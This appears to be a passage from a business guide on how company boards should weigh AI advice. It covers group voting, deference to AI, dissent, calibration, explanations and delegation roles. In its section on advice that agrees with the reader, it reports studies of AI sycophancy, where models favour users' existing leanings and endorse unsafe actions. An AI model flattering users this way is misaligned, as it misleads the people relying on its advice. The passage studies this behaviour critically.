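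Economists have a simpler explanation for some of this silence. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modeled managers who care about looking competent. These managers look less foolish when others make the same mistake, because they can share the blame. They can therefore protect their reputations by copying others, even when their own information favors a different choice.

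Strategic decisions make this imbalance worse. If a director supports the AI's recommendation and the factory fails, she made the same mistake as four colleagues, on the advice of a well-regarded AI. If she objects, loses the vote and the factory succeeds, the minutes record an objection that turned out to be wrong. If she objects and wins, the company never builds the factory, so nobody learns whether she saved it €40 million or cost it a large profit. She gets clear credit only if she loses the vote and the factory then fails, and that is unlikely to make her popular with her colleagues.

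Some evidence points the other way. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) studied online workers who classified images with an AI's help. They accepted about 14% fewer of its recommendations when their evaluator could see how much they relied on it, apparently because they feared seeming to lack judgment of their own. Whether people worry more about seeming to depend on the AI or about seeming to ignore it probably depends on the employer. In a company whose chief executive praises the AI at every meeting, ignoring it is likely to look worse than relying on it.

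### What five directors can add to one AI

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a vote is better than a single judgment. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, if an odd number of voters are each right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right more often than any one of them. As the number of voters grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100%. If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority does worse than one voter alone.

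For five directors who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right when five, four or three of them are:

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 83.7%

The five directors together are therefore right more often than the AI, although each of them alone is right less often. If they all defer to the AI, the board is right only 80% of the time and would have done better without it.

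The board does best by combining both. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 that the most accurate rule gives each independent voter a weight of ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is how often that voter is right. A director's weight is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85 and the AI's is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39, so the AI counts for about 1.6 directors. Three directors cannot outvote the AI and the other two, but four can outvote the AI and the fifth. The weighted vote is right in two situations:

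- The AI is right and no more than three directors oppose it: 0.8 × 0.969 = 77.5%
- The AI is wrong and at least four directors oppose it: 0.2 × 0.528 = 10.6%

That adds up to 88.1%. As the AI improves, the directors add less:

| AI alone | Weighted vote | Directors needed to overrule the AI | Share of decisions in which they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.1% | 4 of 5 | 13% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 4 of 5 | 8% |
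| 95% | 95.6% | All 5 | 1% |
| 99% | 99.0% | Not possible | 0% |

If an AI advisor is right 95% of the time, a board that makes ten strategic decisions a year would overrule it about once every nine years. Directors may then stop forming their own view of each proposal, because those views would almost never change the result.

The directors are unlikely to err independently, though, since directors often have similar careers and read the same papers. Suppose that all five share one view on 30% of decisions, which is right 70% of the time, and judge independently on the rest. The correlation between any two directors' errors is then 0.3. Their majority is right 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 83.7% = 79.6% of the time, slightly less often than the AI. If four directors can still overrule the AI, the combined vote is right 82.7% of the time instead of 88.1%. If the directors always thought alike, five would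 be no more accurate than one, and the board should always follow the AI.

Correlation also changes what a unanimous vote means. With these figures, the AI is right 24% of the time when four of the five directors oppose it, but 53% of the time when all five do. The single supporting vote shows that the directors were not all repeating a shared view, which makes the other four votes more convincing. Real boards don't switch neatly between thinking alike and thinking separately, so the exact figures mean little, but a board that never splits should consider whether its members are forming their own opinions.

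No board knows its accuracy this precisely. The calculation also treats every objection as a vote with 70% accuracy, but some objections report facts that can be checked. If the director is right that the site floods, that fact could settle the matter against the AI and all four of her colleagues, so the board should check it before counting votes.

### How groups behave when an AI takes part

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* that groups caught an AI's mistakes less often than people working alone. They asked 93 individuals and 92 groups of two or three people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a prediction from COMPAS, a statistical risk tool that several US states have used. The groups discussed each of six cases in a chat room until they agreed.

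| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 60% | 73% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 63% | 76% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Made the right prediction | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The groups' small advantage in accuracy could easily be chance. Some of the extra agreement may come from voting alone. If three people each agree with the AI 60% of the time, independently, their majority agrees with it 65% of the time. That is still below the observed 73%. Tiebreaking may also have contributed, since the chat logs show that some groups that couldn't agree deferred to the AI, with one member proposing "let's just go with the machine". Deferring is a reasonable way to end a deadlock if the AI is good, but COMPAS was right on only 57% of the cases. It also stops the discussion just when the members have found something to disagree about.

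An AI can also steer a discussion without recommending anything. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024; first titled *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams*), 20 teams of three or four people had 40 minutes to work out the hidden rules of a treasure-hunt puzzle over video. At fixed intervals, they heard recorded hints from an AI "Puzzle Master", which were useful for some teams and misleading or irrelevant for others. In the minutes after each hint, the teams talked more about whatever it had mentioned than they did at other times.

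This happened even though most participants didn't trust the AI much and 77% did not consider it part of the team. Teams that received bad hints avoided the AI's words for the central parts of the puzzle but still used its words for minor ones. The experiment doesn't show that a real AI advisor would mislead a board, because the messages were scripted and it makes sense for a team to discuss a hint it has just heard. But a board's time is limited, and if the AI's summary has a page on wages and a line on the site, the directors will probably discuss wages much more than the site.

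The influence can last after people stop using the AI. In a second experiment, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer customer complaints and then discussed the work with an interviewer. Riedl and colleagues had set ChatGPT to sound warm for some participants and formal for others. In each reply to the interviewer, participants used an average of 3.00 words from their own version of ChatGPT, compared with 2.79 that appeared in a conversation from the other version. The effect is small, but directors who prepare separately with the same AI may arrive at the meeting already using its words to describe the decision.

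An AI that joins a group discussion can take up much of it. According to a summary by Scott Graffius, *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nia Nixon and colleagues, July 2026) compared 17 teams of three undergraduates with 16 teams of two undergraduates and a small Google model. Each team had 18 minutes to discuss a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. In the mixed teams, the AI talked the most, stuck most closely to what it had already said, and contributed the least new information. A stronger model might contribute more, and the study can't show whether the mixed teams made worse decisions, because a moral dilemma has no right answer.

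*Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) also compared all-human trios with teams of two people and an AI. Members took turns about equally often in both kinds of team, but the number of words per member varied more in the teams with an AI. People followed up on each other's contributions more than on the AI's, possibly because they tended to accept what it said without discussion. A team can therefore seem to agree with an AI when people have only moved on. However, *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) found no significant difference in how much students wrote or how evenly they took part, whether their group had a supportive AI, a contrarian one or none. The median student sent between 10 and 12 messages in all three cases.

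One experiment suggests keeping some people away from the AI. In *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity* (2025), 60 pairs of Chinese university students each wrote two press releases. No one could use AI for the first. For the second, the researchers gave a chatbot to one member of some pairs and to both members of others. Marketing professionals rated the press releases from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

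| | No AI | One member with AI | Both with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 4.98 | 5.65 | 5.25 |
| Minutes taken | 30.5 | 10.0 | 15.2 |
| Difference between what the two members said (0 = identical) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Pairs with one AI user also disagreed more than pairs with two, and the analysis links this disagreement to more varied discussion and better writing. The round without AI is hard to compare with the others because it always came first, when the pairs had less practice, and it used a different product. The comparison between one user and two is fairer because pairs were randomly assigned to those conditions.

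But a press release is not a strategic decision, and someone reading out a chatbot's suggestions will sound different from someone who isn't, even if neither has an original idea. The furniture maker could still try this by asking two of its five directors to prepare for the factory vote without AI, and it would lose little if those two had nothing to add.

### Recording judgments before seeing the advice

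The simplest protection against a cascade is for the directors to write down their views before any of them sees the AI's recommendation. In the earlier example, suppose each director sees the advice before voting, adopts it without further thought half the time, and otherwise votes on her own information. Even the best way of combining the votes is then right only 82.6% of the time, compared with 88.1% if the directors vote before seeing the advice. Seeing it first therefore loses about two-thirds of the accuracy they could have added to the AI's.

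A private vote before discussion isn't enough on its own. In the hiring experiment in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), every participant chose a candidate privately before the discussion. Only a third of the groups that received no further help then agreed on the right candidate. Their members had committed to a choice but had not shared the facts behind it.

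Each of the furniture maker's directors should therefore record how likely the factory is to earn back its cost within ten years, what they know that isn't in the board paper, and what would change their mind. The company secretary could collect the answers and circulate the facts first, without the forecasts or names. *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) found that people who learn the others' preferences at the start pay less attention to the information that follows. The directors can check the new facts, add them to the AI's briefing and only then read its recommendation.

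After reading the AI's advice, the directors should give a second forecast. If their average rises from 44% to 71%, someone should ask what persuaded them. Their answers show whether they learned a fact or an argument from the advice or deferred to the AI because it seemed confident. Deferring may still be right if the AI has the better record, but the board should know it is deferring.

This procedure has drawbacks. People who have put a view in writing may defend it out of pride, which is harmful when the AI's judgment is much better than theirs. It also takes perhaps an hour of each director's time, which is easy to justify for a €40 million factory but not for a new catalog cover. And it fails if the directors have already asked the same AI at home, or if the AI drafted the board paper and slanted it toward its own recommendation.

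### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

If all five directors favor a proposed factory, the chair may ask one of them to argue against it. The Catholic Church used to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against making someone a saint, and Janis recommended appointing one as a defense against groupthink. This seems better than hearing only one recommendation. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of laboratory experiments found that people decided better when a devil's advocate criticized an expert's advice than when they received the advice alone.

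Groups can also organize disagreement through dialectical inquiry, in which one side develops a full counterplan based on opposite assumptions. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared this method with using a devil's advocate in 25 groups working on a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer to produce the plans.

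Neither method works as well as having someone who really disagrees, according to the psychologist Charlan Nemeth. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on how much compensation an injured person should receive. Each participant favored a low amount and learned that two others agreed. For some participants, another person argued for a high amount, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had written all the other people's messages in advance and used identical arguments in both cases, so any difference in the participants' reactions had to come from whether they thought the dissenter meant it.

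*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison of sincere and role-played dissent, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. The paper's own experiment added versions in which participants knew the devil's advocate's real opinion, and measured the solutions people came up with as well as their thoughts. Sincere dissent again worked better than role-playing. *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, gives one reason: it's hard to argue properly with someone who is only pretending. Such a person has no real view to defend or give up.

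Sincere dissenters are useful even when they are wrong, because they break the majority's unanimity. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged which of three lines matched another in length after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. Participants conformed about a third of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, they conformed only about a quarter as often. A dissenter whose answer was even further from the truth than the majority's also led many participants to report what they saw.

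This affects whom the furniture maker appoints to provide effective challenge to the AI's advice. The retired factory director will be more useful if he actually doubts the plan than if the chair has assigned him to doubt it. The recorded forecasts show who the real skeptics are before they have a chance to conform. If one director put the factory's chances at 25%, she should present the case against it. If nobody is below 60%, a devil's advocate is still better than nothing, but the board shouldn't treat an assigned argument as evidence that it has heard the other side.

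### Letting an AI argue the other side

An AI can play devil's advocate at any time, and it has no career to risk by disagreeing. It can't be sincere in the way Nemeth's dissenters were, because it will argue just as readily for the factory if asked. It may still help people share what they know, and Córdova and colleagues have the best evidence for this.

In one experiment, 414 people in 138 groups of three chose among three candidates for a university post. For each candidate, each member saw four facts that the whole group had and two that no one else had. Each member's facts favored a different candidate, so the groups could identify the best one only by combining what they knew. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI followed the chat, summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and offered a counterargument when the group was agreeing too quickly. It was not shown the candidates'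 ratings or told who was best.

Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on the right candidate. With it, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. When it wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without the AI. When it wrote privately, the increase in facts revealed was too small to rule out chance. Groups counted as correct only if all three members chose the right person, and groups with the AI were much more likely to be unanimous, so some of the improvement may have come from the AI helping members agree. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the AI's counterarguments from that of its summaries and encouragement.

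Those participants were strangers of equal standing, and their task had a clear right answer. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied groups with a hierarchy. They put 96 Korean participants into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". They told the seniors to prefer safe choices and the junior to prefer bold ones. The seniors could also decide whether the junior got a bonus. The groups discussed whom to promote and which contractor to hire.

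Every group made one decision without AI. For the other, half of the groups had an AI that posted its own counterarguments to the majority view. In the remaining groups, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it rephrased and posted as if they were its own ideas. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they could not tell that anyone in the group disagreed. The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a seven-point scale:

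| | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Rating of the discussion overall | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The relay was meant to protect the juniors, but they felt less safe and more excluded when they used it. They typed more but did not send more messages, and the increase in typing was no longer statistically significant after Lee and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Interviews suggest why the relay failed. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors watched the group dismiss their arguments and couldn't defend them without revealing whose they were.

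The AI's own counterarguments worked better for the juniors, some of whom said they felt less alone in disagreeing. But only 12 juniors tried each version, and the groups still chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. Neither task had a right answer, so it isn't clear that the groups should have chosen differently. Lee and Lee add in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) that the organizations that most need such a tool may be the least likely to adopt it.

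The furniture maker's production manager has more at stake than a participant's bonus. If she doubts that she can run a second site, an AI shouldn't present her doubt as its own idea, because the directors could easily dismiss it and wouldn't know to ask her about it. She could instead tell the chair of the audit committee, who can question her beforehand, raise her doubt with the directors in person, and delay the vote if they have no answer.

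## Reading confident advice without becoming overconfident

After the furniture maker's directors have written down their own forecasts, they read the AI's recommendation, which calls Poland "the clear choice" for the factory. When a director asks for a number, the AI gives a 75% chance that the factory will earn back its cost within ten years. The director, impressed by five pages of analysis, now believes the chance is 90%. Suppose that events this AI gives a 75% chance happen 60% of the time.

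People might call any of these gaps overconfidence, but they have different causes, and a company has to measure them differently:

| Problem | In the example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's probabilities are too extreme | It gives 75% to events that happen 60% of the time | Compare many stated probabilities with outcomes |
| The prose sounds surer than the probability | "The clear choice" suggests more than 75% | Show people the text without the number, and compare the probability they infer with the model's own |
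| The reader becomes too sure | The director believes 90% | Record the reader's probability before and after reading, and compare both with outcomes over many decisions |

With enough of the advisor's past forecasts, the company can correct for probabilities that are too extreme, for example by reading 75% as 60%. This only helps directors who ask the advisor for a probability.

### How well calibrated AI models are

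Researchers often sort a model's forecasts into bands, such as 50–59% and 60–69%, and compare the average stated probability in each band with how often the events happened. The average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each band, is the expected calibration error. An error of 0.10 means the stated probabilities are too high or too low by about ten percentage points on average.

One leading model was off by far more when it estimated its own chances of resolving open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports these results:

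| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The model's stated chances add up to about 54 successes, but it resolved only nine of the 87 conjectures. Its expected calibration error was therefore about 0.51. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Forecasting the actual success rate of about 10% for every conjecture would have scored 0.09, although nobody knew that rate in advance.

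The model's ranking was still useful. The 26 conjectures it rated at 70% or more included six of the nine it resolved, so a mathematician with time for only 26 would have done well to choose those. Similarly, a company might use an advisor's probabilities to decide which projects to examine first, even if the probabilities are much too high to use in a budget.

Other models have been underconfident. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four AI agents on the tournament's 104 matches. The teams they picked won more often than their stated probabilities implied, with calibration errors from 0.068 for Gemini to 0.116 for Claude. Some of this gap may have been luck, because favorites did unusually well in that tournament. The agents mostly picked the same winners, but their betting returns ranged from an 18% loss to a 10% gain because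 they staked different amounts and gave different weight to the odds. A company can likewise have a reasonable forecast and still lose heavily by staking too much on it.

A single model's calibration also varies with the type of question. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had calibration errors of 0.033 and 0.022 on multiple-choice questions about scientific mechanisms. On questions about whether future advances were feasible, every model tested was overconfident, with errors between 0.16 and 0.31. Whether a company can run its first foreign factory seems closer to a feasibility question than to a multiple-choice one. The older models that Spiro tested also tended to overstate how likely events were, particularly when they gave probabilities near 50%.

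A company can't correct for an AI's overconfidence with a standard adjustment, such as subtracting ten percentage points from every probability the AI gives. It needs a record of the AI's forecasts on similar questions and how they turned out.

### What readers infer from the prose

Even a well-calibrated model can mislead people who see only its prose. Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' estimates of how likely those answers were to be right. Readers overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the models' default explanations, according to the summary of that work in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

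The furniture maker can run a small version of this test. The company secretary deletes the probability from the AI's recommendation and asks five colleagues what chance of success they infer from the text. If their average answer is 90% and the AI's figure was 75%, the recommendation needs rewriting before it reaches the board. Putting the number in the first sentence would probably help more than adding words like "may" and "potentially", which mean different things to different readers.

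### Managers forecasting Nvidia's share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, an article for *Harvard Business Review*, describe what happened when nearly 300 managers and executives consulted either ChatGPT or each other. The participants looked at a recent chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month later. The researchers then randomly assigned them to discuss it in small groups or to ask ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterward, everyone made a second forecast. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, gives the main results:

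| | Consulted ChatGPT | Talked to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | Up $5.11 | Down $2.20 |
| Forecasts with decimals | More common | Less common |
| Accuracy, compared with first forecast | Worse | Better |

The researchers treated decimals as a sign of overconfidence, since nobody can know next month's price to the cent. This is a rough measure, because ChatGPT may have displayed prices with decimals that people copied. A better test would ask managers to give a price range for each of many shares, wide enough that they are 90% sure it will contain the price. If about 90% of the ranges contain the actual price, the managers are well calibrated.

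The accuracy result is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because everyone forecast the price of the same share one month ahead, and the result depends heavily on how that share moved. If Nvidia's shares had risen far enough, the extra $5.11 would have made the ChatGPT group more accurate. The experiment does show that consulting ChatGPT made managers more optimistic than talking to peers did, at least about a share that had been rising.

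*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models forecast that recent trends in share prices will continue, although individual shares' returns tend to reverse over short periods. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic and their confidence intervals too narrow. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, rewording the prompt only modestly reduced the models' reliance on past returns, even though the models could explain the relevant biases.

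The managers who used ChatGPT also worked alone, while the others talked with peers. No group used ChatGPT and then discussed its answers, so some of the difference may come from the lack of conversation. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that peers restrained each other because no one wanted to look naive, while ChatGPT's detailed answers gave managers an illusion of knowledge. They recommend asking an AI first and then debating its answer with colleagues, but the experiment did not test that combination. It also used an older version of ChatGPT without current market data, so a newer model that can search for news might have a different effect.

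### Whether written reasons help people check advice

A director who distrusts a bare recommendation will usually ask for reasons, hoping that a bad argument will expose bad advice. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested this with real applications to MIT Solve, a program that supports social ventures. In total, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 health innovations should advance. The researchers randomly varied whether evaluators worked without AI, saw GPT-4's recommendation alone, or saw it with written reasons.

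Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. The version of the abstract reproduced on the blog Ethical Psychology gives the figure as 19 percentage points. When the AI also gave reasons, people deferred to it more, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone.

Evaluators were much less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong if they saw its reasons. In ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, co-author Charles Ayoubi discusses cases where the AI wrongly recommended rejecting good solutions. Evaluators overrode about 80% of those recommendations when they saw no reasons, but only 40% when they did.

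The 2025 paper reports that evaluators did better with AI recommendations, with or without reasons, than with no AI help. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a revised version of the paper found that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. Both versions judge quality by an expert panel's ratings, so they don't show which ventures will succeed.

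Lane and colleagues found that evaluators followed the AI more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the criteria. Evaluators with many applications to read seem to have used a coherent explanation as a shortcut instead of checking the application themselves. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that reasons made no clear difference on objective criteria but made evaluators 12 percentage points more likely to follow the AI on subjective ones. It is much harder to check a fluent paragraph about a venture's lack of originality than to look up whether the venture has a working prototype. Experts were as susceptible as other evaluators.

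An AI can also write a good argument for a recommendation that it based on something else, so the advice may be flawed even if a director finds no flaw in the argument.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either someone's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw written reasons for it. The reasons made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and had no clear effect on accuracy.

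Reasons can still help if they are easier to check than the question is to answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which checking the AI's explanation took as much work as doing the task, and people accepted the AI's answer. A claim that Polish furniture wages are 40% below those at home, with a link to the official figures, takes a few minutes to check, while a claim that the company has "the right culture for expansion" could take months.

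Giving readers both sides may also help. Palod and colleagues asked 125 people to judge whether an AI's answers to difficult exam problems were correct. Half of the answers were wrong, and few participants could solve the problems themselves. People who saw an argument for each answer accepted 75% of the correct answers and about 58% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an argument against each answer accepted 68% of the correct answers and 47% of the wrong ones. With only 25 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that seeing both sides makes readers less likely to accept wrong answers and also somewhat less likely to accept right ones.

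*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) goes further and suggests hiding the AI's reasons when people screen ideas. It also suggests having an AI write the strongest case for each idea before anyone scores it, which should protect unusual proposals from quick rejection. Hiding the reasons could work for the furniture maker's forty catalog designs. For a €40 million factory, the directors need to see the reasons because they must justify the decision to the owners, but they also have time to check the supporting facts.

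### Why rare errors are hard to catch

A company could pay someone to check every recommendation, but this becomes harder to sustain as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a reviewer of a very reliable AI spends almost all their effort checking correct answers, so the company has to pay more to keep them attentive.

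Suppose checking one recommendation costs a reviewer €10 in time and effort and finds every error. The company pays a fixed amount for each correct final answer, whether or not the reviewer had to change it.

| | AI wrong 20% of the time | AI wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 recommendations | 20 | 2 |
| Chance of ten correct recommendations in a row | 11% | 82% |
| Correct answers if the reviewer checks nothing | 80 | 98 |
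| Correct answers if the reviewer checks everything | 100 | 100 |
| Pay per correct answer that makes checking worthwhile | €50 | €500 |
| Total pay for 100 correct answers | €5,000 | €50,000 |

Checking all 100 recommendations costs the reviewer €1,000, whichever AI produced them. With the weaker AI, the reviewer is paid for 20 more correct answers and so needs at least €50 for each. With the stronger AI, the reviewer is paid for only two more and needs at least €500 for each. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that when pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the amount needed to keep a risk-neutral reviewer working grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the AI's error rate. More complicated payment schemes based only on accuracy may slow this growth but cannot stop it.

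Most of the €50,000 pays the reviewer to check answers the AI got right. If the company pays only for mistakes the reviewer finds, €1,000 is enough with either AI, but it buys 20 corrections at €50 each with one and two at €500 each with the other. €500 is a low price for correcting a serious mistake about the factory but too much for a catalog caption.

It may take years to discover that a strategic recommendation was wrong, and the reviewer can't wait that long to be paid. The company can still reward people for finding faults that are visible now, such as a wrong wage figure, an invented source or a missing option.

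A better AI can be worth having even if its reviewer stops paying attention. Suppose a weaker AI makes 20 errors in 100 recommendations and an alert reviewer catches 80% of them, leaving four. If a stronger AI makes two errors and a bored reviewer catches 10% of them, an average of 1.8 remain. The Wharton summary notes that some leaders may rationally choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. In this example, that choice would make sense only if the stronger AI's remaining errors were, on average, more than twice as harmful.

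Yin and colleagues propose planting errors for reviewers to find. If the company adds five deliberately wrong recommendations to every 100 and pays €200 for each one found, a reviewer who checks everything earns €1,000 from the planted errors, however rarely the AI makes its own mistakes. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The furniture maker could use this with staff who check hundreds of the AI's figures a year. It would need to tell them in advance and remove every planted error before the papers reach the board.

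Bastani and Cachon also recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because reviewers then know where to look. The furniture maker can get some of this benefit by listing the advisor's known weaknesses in its inventory entry and checking advice in those areas first.

### Advice that agrees with the reader

An AI advisor can also make people overconfident by telling them what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured it in 30 kinds of decision, from dividing money between investments to forecasting the stock market. Their 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or went straight to a final choice.

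The AI gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found that this imbalance was about average, with no clear trend toward more flattery in newer models.

Yet talking to the AI moved people away from their initial leanings on average, the opposite of what 82% of 249 surveyed researchers had predicted. Even a flattering advisor seems to have mentioned enough facts and counterarguments to change some minds. On tasks with a right answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how much results vary between people) and confidence by 0.14, so the extra confidence was at least partly justified. An AI instructed to flatter more moved people away from their leanings less, but it still didn't make their choices clearly more extreme than those of people without AI.

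These participants had little reason to defend their first thoughts. An executive who has promoted a factory for two years has much more to lose by changing course and may keep asking until the AI helps, as Krafton's chief executive did.

Other studies measure what models write but not how it affects decisions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research showing that AI systems giving personal advice endorse users' actions more often than people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested the effect of information from earlier chats. Participants used GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, and models given those conversations, or a profile based on them, were often less willing to suggest that a user had done something wrong. A director who has discussed the Polish factory with the same chatbot for months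 should therefore not treat its support as a fresh opinion.

### Questions to ask before acting on the advice

A director can start by asking the AI for a probability and for what would change it. Suppose the AI gives an 80% chance that a new factory will open on schedule. It then puts the chance at 90% if the town grants a building permit by 30 April and 40% if it doesn't, with a 60% chance that the permit arrives by then. Those answers imply an overall chance of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%, which contradicts the original 80%. The AI may correct the mistake when the director points it out, but the director now knows that it didn't calculate the first figure carefully. The answers also give the board a reason to review the plan on 30 April, when it will know whether the permit has arrived.

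The director should ask for the case against the factory without revealing a preference. The safest way is to start a new conversation with the memory turned off, describe the plan as one an unnamed company is considering, and ask for the strongest arguments on both sides. Since an AI will generate arguments for either side on request, its objections should count only if they include a fact the directors hadn't considered and can check.

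The director should also compare the AI's probability with a base rate. If only three in ten comparable factories opened on time, the odds before considering this project's details are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43 to 1. A forecast of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. To justify that forecast, the details would have to be 4 ÷ 0.43, or about nine times, as likely in a project that opens on time as in one that opens late. If the AI's best evidence is that the builder is experienced, and experienced builders are twice as common among on-time projects as among late ones, the chance of opening on time rises only from 30% to 46%. The company should then budget for a late opening.

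## Choosing how much to delegate, with a worked acquisition decision

Questioning an AI this closely makes sense for a factory, but a company can't do it for the thousands of smaller decisions it makes each year. It has to settle in advance how much say the AI gets in each kind of decision. There are four main roles to choose from:

- A critic looks for faults in a plan that people have written. It may also give probabilities, but nobody needs a reason to disagree with it.
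- A ranker puts options in order, and people choose among the top ones.
- A default recommendation takes effect unless someone records a reason to depart from it.
- A decider's answer takes effect without anyone's approval.

### Four questions that set the role

| Highest role for the AI | Can the organization reverse the decision? | When will the result, or a good early sign of it, be clear? | How much depends on the organization's own execution? | How many other decisions rest on the same advisor? |
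|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | Within days, at little cost | Within weeks | Very little | Few, or many small ones that staff can correct together |
| Default recommendation | Within a year, at a modest loss | Within a year | Some | A few large ones |
| Ranker | Only in part, at a loss it can absorb | Within three years | About half | Many |
| Critic | No | Later, or never | Most of it | Nearly all the large ones |

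Each answer points to a row, and the AI gets the lowest role that any answer points to. Quick results, for example, help a company notice a mistake but don't recover the money it has spent. No one has tested these cut-offs, so a company should adjust them to what it can afford to lose, preferably before anyone favors a particular project.

Here is how the rule works for four decisions:

| Decision | Reversal | Result | Execution | Other decisions | Role |
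|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An online shop adjusts 3,000 prices, within 5% of levels its staff have set | Decider | Decider | Decider | Decider | Decider |
| A venture fund chooses 100 of 2,000 start-ups to meet | Default | Ranker | Decider | Ranker | Ranker |
| A manufacturer enters a market through a distributor, on a one-year contract | Default | Default | Default | Default | Default |
| A manufacturer buys a competitor | Critic | Critic | Ranker | Default | Critic |

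The fund's AI is limited to ranking partly because every pitch goes through it. If it undervalues founders of a certain kind, the fund will never meet any of them. To look for such a pattern, the fund could meet ten randomly chosen rejected start-ups each year.

If the manufacturer entered the same market by building a factory, the AI would critique the plan instead of making the default recommendation. A company that wants to rely more on its AI can therefore start with a smaller, more reversible version of the decision.

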